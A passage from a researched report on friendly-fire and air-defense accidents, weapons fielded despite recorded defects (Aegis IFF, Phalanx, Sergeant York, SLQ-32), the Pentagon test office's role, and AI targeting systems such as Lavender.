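The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had warned about this kind of failure 12 years earlier. In October and November 2011, the Navy tested its new Mode 5 equipment under realistic conditions, although bad weather cut the test short. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, from its fiscal 2012 reporting, describes problems connecting Mode 5 to Aegis that "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences." Mode 5 identifications also did not pass accurately and promptly through the Cooperative Engagement Capability. DOT&E asked the Navy to fix both problems. The individual Mode 5 components had met their requirements, and the Navy approved full-rate production in July 2012, the same month DOT&E issued its test report.

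The sailors on Gettysburg described the same two problems: Mode 5 replies did not appear on the display, and IFF data did not match the shared tracks. Their accounts do not prove that a single defect had survived since 2011, because the program office issued new software after that year's test. The joint test of 2013 revealed no new Mode 5 deficiencies, although Aegis still could not make full use of the mode. That test did expose a related weakness. DOT&E reported that some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16 because they used different versions of the message standard. Both warnings concerned the connections between systems, where a component can fail even after passing its own test.

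DOT&E's public reports on Aegis for fiscal 2016, 2018 through 2021, and 2024 cover the ship's wider combat software, Baseline 9, and do not mention Mode 5. They repeatedly describe ships deploying before testing was finished. *Aegis Modernization*, the fiscal 2016 report, found that two ships had deployed in 2015 before anyone had enough data to judge whether the software was effective. Unstable operator consoles had disrupted the tests. The Navy had not acted on DOT&E's earlier advice to finish testing and reporting before each deployment.

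Some of the test results were favorable. For fiscal 2019, DOT&E's *Aegis* rated two early versions of Baseline 9 operationally suitable, meaning that crews could rely on them and maintain them in service. Their air defense performance against single missiles was consistent with that of older versions. But DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2020 rated the next cruiser version less suitable than its predecessors. The fiscal 2021 edition reported that the Navy then canceled a test of a later version, 9.2.1, because the test ship was unavailable. It also raised concerns about the reliability of the displays.

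American Homefront Project (2025) reported that Gettysburg sailed with the latest version of Aegis. This was probably a form of Baseline 9.2, which the Navy had planned for cruisers with Gettysburg's type of radar. In its report for fiscal 2024, which ended in September as the ship deployed, DOT&E still had too little data to say whether these versions were effective or suitable. Testing continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the displays and the radar. DOT&E approved the master plan for testing the software that September.

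The missing tests are weaker evidence against the Navy than the Mode 5 warning. They show only that the Navy did not know how well the software worked, whereas the 2011 test had specifically identified the danger that it might lead a crew to shoot at a friendly jet. By December 2024, the Navy also knew of the problem more directly, because sailors on the Gettysburg itself were experiencing IFF failures. There is no public evidence that anyone had a fix ready before the shootdown.

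### How much of the blame belongs to the captain

Investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it was wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up as forcefully as their training required.

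The redactions make this finding hard to check, because the public cannot see most of the data points. The situation was also more ambiguous than the verdict suggests. A jet coming in to land flies toward the carrier, as would a cruise missile aimed at it. Missiles had been arriving that night, so an unknown track was much more likely to be hostile than it had been for the Patriot crews in Iraq. The investigators wrote that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained Hodges, and that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding of what was happening.

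The better argument against Hodges is the investigators' conclusion that, in the weeks before the shootdown, he could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch. A captain who knows that IFF is unreliable can order the crew to check with the carrier by voice before firing at an unknown track nearby. No published account describes such an order on Gettysburg. It would have slowed the crew's response to a real attack somewhat, but that would have been a much smaller loss than taking the ship out of service.

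The same argument applies to his superiors, who could have imposed that restriction or kept the ship with the group longer. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the strike group's equipment and proficiency.

Faulty software alone does not explain the shootdown. More than 30 Navy surface ships had fought in the region, and the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, yet the accounts of the investigation describe only Gettysburg shooting down a friendly plane. This supports the finding that the crew's training and the captain's judgment made a difference. But the Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), overemphasizes human factors. It attributes the incident to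 a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup," and omits the IFF and Link 16 faults.

Gettysburg's crew made nearly the opposite mistake from the crew of Vincennes in 1988. The Vincennes crew acted on false spoken reports about an airliner even though the ship's computer had the right information. Gettysburg's computer lacked the right identification, and investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on its display. Both cruisers had missed training with other ships, and both captains had to decide during a battle. The Navy blamed Gettysburg's captain and paid to repair the equipment, whereas after the 1988 shootdown it had excused the captain and praised the equipment.

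Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour. Navy officials said they had held people accountable but refused to give details.

### Repairs and retraining

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. One senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board." The officer did not say when the Navy discovered this. Either it knew before the shootdown and left other crews exposed to a danger it understood, or it learned afterward, and a year of heavy combat had not been enough for it to connect scattered complaints. The officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults, which suggests that the repairs were unfinished.

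The Navy also started 15 retraining initiatives through the center that develops tactics for its surface ships, and assigned a new Office of Warfighting Advantage to work lessons from accidents into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of commands. Investigators found that an account of the ejection had reached social media because some aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat.

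In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, the Navy tested Baseline 9.2.1 on Gettysburg's sister ship Chosin. According to the fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, exercises with a destroyer revealed performance problems in Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, and mechanical and electrical trouble aboard Chosin shortened the test. The Navy expects to finish testing this family of software in fiscal 2027 and plans to keep both cruisers until fiscal 2030.

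## Air defense accidents with other or disputed causes

Discussions of automated weapons often cite five other incidents alongside the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns. Most are poor examples of weapons fielded despite known failure modes. Only one, an accident with a South African anti-aircraft gun, has fairly good evidence that somebody knew of the defect before it killed anyone, and that defect was mechanical.

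### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter cannon that ships use as a last defense against missiles. On February 25, 1991, hours before the Scud strike at Dhahran, rounds from a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett hit the battleship Missouri off the coast of Kuwait.

Both crews had reason to be nervous, because Iraq had fired two Silkworm missiles at Missouri before dawn. One fell into the sea and a British destroyer shot down the other. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a second alarm that afternoon, when the crew of another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited. Missouri launched chaff as a decoy, and it fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's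 Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired.

The Navy later described the damage as "superficial." An online encyclopedia article, *USS Jarrett*, reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries, and places the accident during the morning's real attack. The War Zone's version is more convincing because it draws on video from inside Missouri that shows two separate alarms.

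This is the clearest failure of automation among the five, since nobody aimed at Missouri. Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so an engineer could easily have predicted that a gun firing on radar data alone might shoot at it. But no public account shows that anyone had recorded this danger for ships sailing close together. The accident also depended on a false alarm raised by people.

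The crew had a good argument for using automatic mode, since a gun that needs permission to fire is little use if its operators may not manage to give it in time. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate Stark in 1987, the Stark's crew put the Phalanx on standby about a minute before the first missile hit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*. A lookout reported the missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer who needed it.

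### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On June 4, 1996, an American A-6E attack plane was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. Yugiri's crew were supposed to identify the plane, then find the target behind it and open fire. The ship's Phalanx shot down the plane instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them.

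Japanese officials at first suspected the gun. The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) quotes one who thought mechanical failure might be a cause. Others said that the American-made Phalanx was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the plane. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the plane, but a Japanese official told Reuters that the cable between them was only 100 meters long, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. If the Japanese figure is right, the plane was very close to the target for a gun that fires 50 rounds a second.

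Japan's Defense Agency blamed its own officers that October. The agency found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the crew contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had missed the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). This finding deserves some trust because a fault in the American gun would have been less embarrassing for Japan, where one F-15 had shot down another in an exercise seven months earlier.

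The published summary does not explain why the programming meant to protect the plane failed to do so. Perhaps it never existed in the form officials described, or the early order kept it from working. Later versions of the Phalanx have cameras that let a crew see what the gun is pointing at, which would have helped on a clear day like that one. There is no public evidence that anyone had reported a relevant defect before the exercise.

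### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On October 12, 2007, an Oerlikon 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 15 at the South African army's training center at Lohatla. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the next day, described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

Defense Minister Mosiuoa Lekota gave parliament a very different account four days after the accident. He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart. The right-hand gun jammed, technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, and it then swung left and fired along the row. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports his figure of 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in an eighth of a second. That figure cannot be right, because it implies at least 120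 shells a second, far more than such a gun can fire. Engelbrecht's later article *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds, which is much more plausible.

Lekota also said that all the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aim at the target and clamp the barrel so that it cannot move sideways. Software sets the limits of movement only in electric mode. If he was right, the computer was not aiming the gun when it swung.

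Richard Young, an engineer who headed a defense company, made the main case against the software. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns "go out of control several times" during trials in the mid-1990s, when his company was working on upgrades. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard of a warning from Oerlikon that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, without Oerlikon's help because of an arms embargo. Young thought that year-by-year funding had rushed the work.

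Others doubted this explanation within a week. Jim O'Halloran, an air defense specialist at Jane's, suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret. He called the incident a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control," according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

O'Halloran was right that the failure was mechanical, but the army's board of inquiry found a different mechanism. A connection had broken between the lever that selects the gun's hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) also reports that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained how to maintain or correct the part. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

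Somebody had therefore seen the failure in service, but the South African army apparently had not heard of it. The evidence comes from only one side, and Lekota's ministry had an interest in placing the blame abroad. Lekota did not name the manufacturer or say when the foreign failure happened, and Oerlikon's local agent had not answered ITWeb's questions in October.

If Young's claim about the 1990s trials is accurate, South African testers had also seen these guns swing out of control. But he made the claim after the accident, and nobody has published a link between what he saw and the broken part. His later criticism is stronger. He believed that the crew had not fitted end-stops, which cut a gun's power and physically keep it from turning outside a set arc. Working end-stops should have protected the soldiers to the left whatever had broken inside the mount. The board found no human negligence,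 but the published accounts of its findings do not answer this criticism.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the United States to strike back and had moved mobile missile launchers around the capital, some close to the international airport.

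According to Iran, the crew of a Tor-M1 launcher failed to realign it with north after moving it at 4:54 a.m., so its directions were off by 105 degrees. Flight 752 took off at 6:12 from the airport, southeast of the launcher, but on the operator's screen it seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. He tried to report it to a coordination center, then fired without permission. The center had cleared the flight for takeoff only minutes before and might have noticed the error, but Janes reports that, according to Iran's investigators, recorded data indicated that the center never received his message.

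Canada lost 55 citizens on PS752 and had no power to run its own inquiry inside Iran. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Canadian air safety investigators Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called Iran's account plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They also objected that the account left out the operator's training and why he could not reach his commanders.

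In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a separate team with access to classified intelligence found the launcher's specifications consistent with a misalignment but thought that this alone should not have led to a shootdown. Four airliners had taken off safely between the launcher's move and Flight 752's departure. If the launcher was operating, all four should have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator's commanders had repeated chances to notice. Iran said that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Canadian team reasonably doubted this, because a unit moved to meet an expected attack was unlikely to sit idle for more than an hour, but only Iran has the data that could settle the question.

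No public evidence suggests that the Tor-M1 had a known, unfixed defect. But the danger that an air defense crew would mistake an airliner for an attacker was on record. Iran said its military had assessed this risk beforehand and rated it "low" for flights leaving Tehran and "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border. Iran kept the airspace open and took one precaution that applied to Flight 752, requiring military approval before takeoff.

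That precaution could protect an airliner only if the information reached the launcher. Iranian officers suggested that their communications might have been overloaded, which the Canadian team considered consistent with its own assessment. The team found no evidence of jamming. It also pointed out that Iran knew the danger from experience, because Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Canada's summary, Iran's military reassessed the risk after Flight 752 was shot down and again concluded that the flight had been safe to depart.

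The case therefore resembles the 2003 loss of the Tornado, when a Patriot crew was also largely cut off from its headquarters. The launcher's alignment explains less than the decision to put it on high alert beside an open airport with only one precaution, which could easily fail. Crews make setup errors, and a commander with a working link to the crew could have caught this one.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

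Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

Many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. The article offered no evidence that AI was involved.

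The Wall Street Journal had already reported otherwise, citing unnamed sources who said the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) found some support for this in video of one of the losses. The jet was flying straight and level when a fairly small explosion hit it, which suggests a heat-seeking missile of a kind the F/A-18 carries. An F-15E's sensors do not warn the crew of heat-seeking missiles, but a radar-guided one would probably have set off an alarm.

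If the report is right, this was not an automated engagement. An IFF failure might have contributed, but The Aviationist notes that Western procedures call for a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when other means fail. Pilots do make such mistakes. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in the region on December 4, 2026.

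The F/A-18 account is still unconfirmed. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, noted that the Journal's report "remains uncorroborated." In June, three Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking credit, claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the jets. In December, Toropin was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, which could include a fighter on patrol. No published finding identifies any defect.

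The defenders in Kuwait also failed to stop a real attack on March 1, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). The attack gave anyone watching for another drone a strong reason to shoot early.

### Early blame and missing cases

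First reports of the accidents at Lohatla, on Yugiri and over Kuwait blamed a machine, and later accounts changed the explanation each time. The change took more than four months for Yugiri and more than three for Lohatla. Blaming the equipment early appeals to officials who do not want to accuse their own crews, and a runaway computer makes a more dramatic story than a broken pin. Later accounts are not necessarily better, because armed forces usually investigate themselves and a verdict of human error can end an inquiry before anyone explains what the equipment did. An explanation from the first week is best treated as a guess until investigators with access to the recorded data and the wreckage have published their reasons.

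Even well-investigated accidents cannot show how dangerous a known defect usually is. People look hardest for old warnings after an accident, so a collection of accidents omits weapons that had known defects but harmed nobody.

Suppose that 1,000 weapons enter service and ten have a serious accident, and that investigators find an earlier warning in eight of the ten cases. That looks damning. What it means depends on the other 990:

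| Accident-free weapons with a recorded defect | Accident rate with a recorded defect | Accident rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 198 of 990 (20%) | 8 of 206 (3.9%) | 2 of 794 (0.25%) |
| 495 of 990 (50%) | 8 of 503 (1.6%) | 2 of 497 (0.4%) |
| 792 of 990 (80%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

A recorded defect makes an accident about 15 times as likely in the first row but makes no difference in the last, although the accident files are identical in both.

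The Lohatla accident provides rare evidence about the missing group. Ten guns had sheared pins, but the published findings mention only one that killed anyone. The army learned about the others because it inspected them after the accident. The other ships with Gettysburg's IFF trouble also belong in that group. Neither example proves that the defects were tolerable. The pins may have broken recently, and the other ships may have been lucky or had fewer friendly jets flying toward them.

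This problem weakens any claim that warnings usually come true, but not the case against a person who knew of a particular danger and could easily have reduced it. The Army's failure to tell Patriot crews how often to restart their computers was a mistake no matter how many other defects turned out to be harmless. An official deciding whether to field a weapon with a recorded defect needs to know the accident rate among all such weapons, which can't be calculated from accident reports alone.

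## The Sergeant York gun, a weapon stopped by its tests, 1985

Accident files also omit weapons that somebody stopped in time. The Sergeant York was a radar-directed antiaircraft gun that the US Army put into production with faults already on record. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it on August 27, 1985, after Ford Aerospace had delivered 64 of the 614 guns the Army wanted. No unit took the gun to war, so nobody knows how much harm its faults would have done.

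### Production before testing

The Army wanted the gun because Soviet attack helicopters were getting longer-range missiles, according to FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*. The Army's existing gun, the Vulcan, reached about 1,200 meters, while the new missiles reached 3,000 to 5,000. The program began in February 1977, and the Army planned to have guns ready for use within about six and a half years. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the fullest public account of the program, reports that seven other large Army weapons had taken nearly 12 years on average.

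The plan relied on parts already proven in other weapons and on concurrency, meaning that the winning contractor would finish developing the gun while starting to build it. Ford's design put two 40-millimeter guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's on an old tank chassis. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the two competing contractors trade away any of 43 others to save money, so Ford left out night vision. Army officials held two-day reviews with each contractor every quarter and otherwise mostly left them alone.

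The Army knew this was risky and negotiated two protections. Ford fixed its prices in advance for the first three yearly batches, and it promised to repair design faults at its own expense. Both helped control costs, but the Army had to accept each price by a set date whether or not the gun worked, which gave officials a reason to keep buying. The warranty covered only the contract's specifications, which engineers checked under controlled conditions, so Ford owed nothing if the gun met them but still failed to protect troops.

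The prototypes that reached the Army in 1980 were so immature that it canceled a 30-day demonstration and started the competitive trials late. It chose Ford in May 1981. A check test the following winter did not show that Ford had corrected all the deficiencies, but the Pentagon approved production in May 1982. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) cites the Pentagon's inspector general, who said that the Army had released the complete operational results only after that decision and accused the Army of analyzing the engineering results selectively.

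Testers then planned an endurance trial of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress reported only that testers had completed fewer events than planned. It omitted a faulty safety switch that could have let the turret crush a crew member against the hull. By then the Army had also ordered the second batch, bringing its orders to 146 guns at a target price of about $789 million.

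These faults fall under the second grade of knowledge, failures seen in tests. GAO had urged caution in 1980, 1982 and 1983. The Pentagon replied that it had identified remedies, that the Army needed the gun urgently, and that a delay would lose the good prices.

The Pentagon had made similar choices in other programs. GAO's 1985 report compared the Sergeant York with four other weapons that were in development and production at the same time.

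| Weapon | First production decision | What operational testers had by then |
|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missile | April 1980 | Inconclusive results, including four crashes |
| F/A-18 fighter | April 1980 | A short trial of an aircraft too immature to assess |
| HARM anti-radiation missile | December 1980 | Mostly observation of the developers' test firings |
| B-1B bomber | October 1981 | Nothing, since operational testing began three years later |
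| Sergeant York | May 1982 | A short check test |

Starting production early is risky, but it sometimes produces a useful weapon. In 1976 the Navy's testers predicted that the F/A-18 program "would move ahead whether proper testing had been accomplished or not." They were right, yet the Navy was still flying the aircraft in combat over Iraq in 2003. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way and put it into service in just over six years. Unlike the Sergeant York, the rocket launcher needed no radar and did not have to hit moving targets. The Army also tested the launcher in the field before committing to full production.

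### What was wrong with the gun

The gun had the most difficulty with hovering helicopters, because radar usually distinguishes aircraft from the ground by their movement and a hovering helicopter barely moves. In early trials the radar confused helicopters with trees, and the raised gun barrels obstructed the radar. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate that production guns had yet to meet some specifications, including the one for classifying targets with the search radar.

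The gun was also slow to open fire. The Army had asked for it to fire within five seconds of a target's appearance and later relaxed this to eight. Prototypes reportedly took 10 or 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and up to 19 against fast aircraft. A helicopter could rise from behind a hill, fire and drop back out of sight in that time.

No repair to the radar or computer would have solved the problem of range, because the specification itself fell short, as with Aegis. The Army had asked for a gun that could engage targets at 3,000 meters, but in the 1985 trials helicopters hovered farther away than that and destroyed the forces the gun was supposed to protect. The Pentagon acknowledged that the helicopters were beyond the range for which Ford had designed the gun.

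Production guns met 141 of the 163 specifications that engineers checked between December 1984 and May 1985. Their reliability was much worse than that total suggests:

| Measure | Required | Result in the 1985 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and turret drive | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average time to repair | 1 hour or less | 2 hours |

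The 64 percent figure excluded time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork. Army evaluators estimated that including that time would have lowered it to 33 percent.

### One set of trials, four verdicts

From April to June 1985, soldiers used the gun in 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, against aircraft attacking a simulated ground force. The Army would judge it effective if friendly losses were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan.

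The Army center that ran the experiment thought 51 trials might be too few, so it gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency removed some trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the standard. In a third assessment, finished on August 22, the Army called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the standard's limitations. The Pentagon's new operational test office, DOT&E, examined the same data and judged the gun a marginal improvement that could not adequately protect friendly forces or stay in working order.

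The Pentagon later told GAO that the first verdict was only a quick look and that the Army's later reviewers had better data. That may explain part of the shift, but the Army judged whether the gun was better than the Vulcan, while DOT&E judged whether it did its job. DOT&E's assessment was more useful because even the Army admitted that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters, the threat that had made a new gun urgent.

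### The reviewing stand and the latrine fan

Two stories about the gun are better known than any of these results, though neither appears in GAO's accounts of the tests. In one, the computer swung the guns toward the reviewing stand at a February 1982 demonstration for officers and members of Congress, and several guests hurt themselves diving for cover. In the other, the radar locked on to a latrine fan.

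Michael Duffy of the trade publication Defense Week broke the fan story. The Washington Monthly reported that Ford officials then asked him to call the target a "building fan" or an "exhaust fan." If so, Ford objected to the wording but did not deny the event. By the time the gun was cancelled, the story was familiar enough for The Christian Science Monitor to joke about the threat to latrines in *Scrapping the York gun*.

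The reviewing-stand story also rests on press accounts. A Ford manager reportedly blamed the trouble on washing the vehicle beforehand, which suggests the demonstration did go wrong, but the injuries are harder to confirm. There was enough evidence to condemn the gun without either story.

According to Defense Media Network, Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, accused the Army of faking some tests, including some in which target drones carried radar reflectors. Testers often fit reflectors to small drones to make them look like full-sized aircraft on radar, so the reflectors alone do not prove his charge.

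### Why Weinberger could stop it

The Pentagon had started to slow the program before DOT&E had a director. Early in 1984, the under secretary for research told the Army not to order the third batch until it had solid test results. A five-day trial that summer was too limited to be conclusive. The crews did well and hit moving targets, but the gun struggled to keep up with the Army's older M60 tanks and broke down too often. In September Weinberger withheld the next year's production money until after the 1985 tests.

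Congress then barred Weinberger from spending more on the gun until he certified that it met every performance specification in Ford's contract, Time reported. The gun missed 22 of them, so he could hardly have certified it even if DOT&E had approved of its performance in the field.

Political pressure also favored cancellation. The day after the decision, the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* called the gun "a loser almost from the start." Legislators wanted the Pentagon to help reduce the deficit, and a congressional aide told Time that canceling the gun was vital to Weinberger's remaining credibility with them.

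Ford may not have lobbied very hard for the gun. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) cited one insider who said the company had expected to lose more than $200 million on the contract and another who called that figure greatly exaggerated. James Maloney, a retired general who had headed the Army's air defense center, described Ford's lobbying as "less than vigorous."

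Senior Army officers fought the cancellation. Five days before the announcement, they told Weinberger that they could have 263 finished guns for another $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). Each additional gun would cost about $1 million, compared with an average of $6.6 million across the $4.04 billion program. Suppliers had already made many of the parts, including 200 radars, and stopping would cost nearly as much as finishing.

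The final accounts support the Army on that point. It had spent about $1.2 billion by the cancellation, and the program's final cost was $1.445 billion, so stopping cost roughly $245 million. (The $1.8 billion that newspapers usually quoted was Weinberger's early estimate.) Weinberger also agreed that the gun was better than anything the Army had. The Army therefore had a respectable case for finishing 263 guns, if it could have kept them running and stopped there, but a much weaker case for all 614, since canceling them saved about $3 billion.

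Canceling the gun was easier in peacetime. The Vulcan remained in service, and no American division was under attack from the helicopters it could not reach. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* pointed out that the cancellation left the Army with no weapon to counter those helicopters. No soldiers died because of this gap in a war with the Soviet Union, but Weinberger could not have known that when he made the decision.

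DOT&E played a more limited part than the gun's reputation as the office's first success implies. It had no power to cancel a program, and officials above the Army had already withheld the money. But without DOT&E, Weinberger would have had only the Army's favorable reading of the trials.

### The SLQ-32, which nobody stopped

The Navy's SLQ-32 went into production despite similar objections and remained in production. The system, a ship's main electronic defense against missiles, detects their radar signals and warns the crew, and some versions can also jam them. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993) reports that the SLQ-32's first operational test, in 1976, revealed serious flaws, whose details are classified. The Navy's testers thought the system still improved a ship's chances, but advised correcting the design and testing it again before starting production.

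The Navy approved production in 1977 anyway, mainly to use money it already had and avoid a delay of at least a year. The Pentagon limited production to six systems a month until the SLQ-32 passed further tests. The program manager promised enough information after two years to decide whether to continue. By late 1978 no new operational tests had taken place, and the Navy asked for the next two years' money so that it would not have to renegotiate the contract.

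Tests from 1979 to 1982 showed that the repairs had failed. The testers found two versions ineffective as replacements for equipment the Navy already had. In November 1983 the Navy authorized full-rate production after telling the Pentagon that the system was effective and not disclosing its many problems. It had already bought 320 systems, about 73 percent of the number it planned to have by 1992.

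The Navy later made more than 4,200 modifications to the SLQ-32, costing over $300 million, and lost track of which ships had which version. When an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate Stark in 1987, the crew said the ship's SLQ-32 detected the jet but did not identify its missiles. Fleet commanders refused further installations in 1989. After a 1992 test, the Navy's testers declared one version effective, but GAO objected that the test had used a single ship and lacked the dense radar signals of a real battle.

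The Pentagon could refuse the Sergeant York's third batch, and it could hold the Navy to six SLQ-32 systems a month until the SLQ-32 passed its tests. Officials outside the Army asked for the gun's test results and withheld money until they had them, but the Pentagon handed control of the SLQ-32 to the Navy and never checked. Secrecy probably protected the SLQ-32 too, since reporters and members of Congress can't easily ridicule a failure whose details are classified.

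### The test office after the Sergeant York

In September 1983, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create DOT&E. The Pentagon set it up that November, the same month the Navy approved the SLQ-32 for full production. Its first director, Jack Krings, took office in April 1985, as the Sergeant York's decisive trials began.

The new law would not have prevented the Army's early purchases, because its restriction applies only to full-rate production and all 146 guns were in the initial batches. GAO therefore wanted DOT&E to tell Congress what was missing whenever a weapon entered even limited production without its key tests. An earlier draft would have required the director to justify such decisions, but GAO dropped that requirement after the Pentagon objected that accepting the risk was its decision-makers' job.

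DOT&E's influence has varied since then. By 1988, Time was reporting that GAO considered the office a failure. In 2012 the Navy approved Mode 5 for full-rate production in the same month that DOT&E reported Mode 5's trouble with Aegis. Testing had revealed the defect, as it had with the Sergeant York, but this time nobody who controlled the money held back production.

The staff cuts of May 2025 had left the office with about half its civilian positions by January 2026. The law still requires it to report to Congress, but to recheck a service's conclusions, as it did with the Sergeant York, it needs analysts with time to go through the trial data themselves.

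The public has also lost access to DOT&E's findings. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983* described how the services had run their tests, including that soldiers had only 11 days with a single Sergeant York prototype, but deliberately left out how well any weapon had performed. Later editions named specific defects, including those in Mode 5, but the office took all its public reports off its website in 2026.

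## AI targeting software and autonomous drones since 2023

Engineers traced the Patriot clock error to a truncated number, and a board of inquiry traced the Lohatla accident to a broken connection. Software that learns from data seldom has a fault anyone can locate so exactly. Developers train it on labeled examples until it finds statistical patterns that separate, say, tanks from trucks, and it then scores each new case. Some scores are wrong, often for reasons nobody can identify, but people can estimate the software's error rate by checking a sample by hand.

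An official who learns that a target-finding program is wrong one time in ten knows before the first strike that it will select some of the wrong people, though not which ones. More data or a stricter cutoff may lower the error rate, but no single fix will bring it to zero. The official has to decide how many errors to accept and how thoroughly people should check for them.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system for identifying suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, is the main account of the system. The investigation relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

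By their account, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on features shared with known militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why it had chosen someone.

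One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This could catch a case where a militant's phone had passed to a woman. It could not catch other mistakes the officers described, such as confusing a militant with a police officer, a civil defense worker or a man with the same name, so it did little to reduce the 10 percent error rate.

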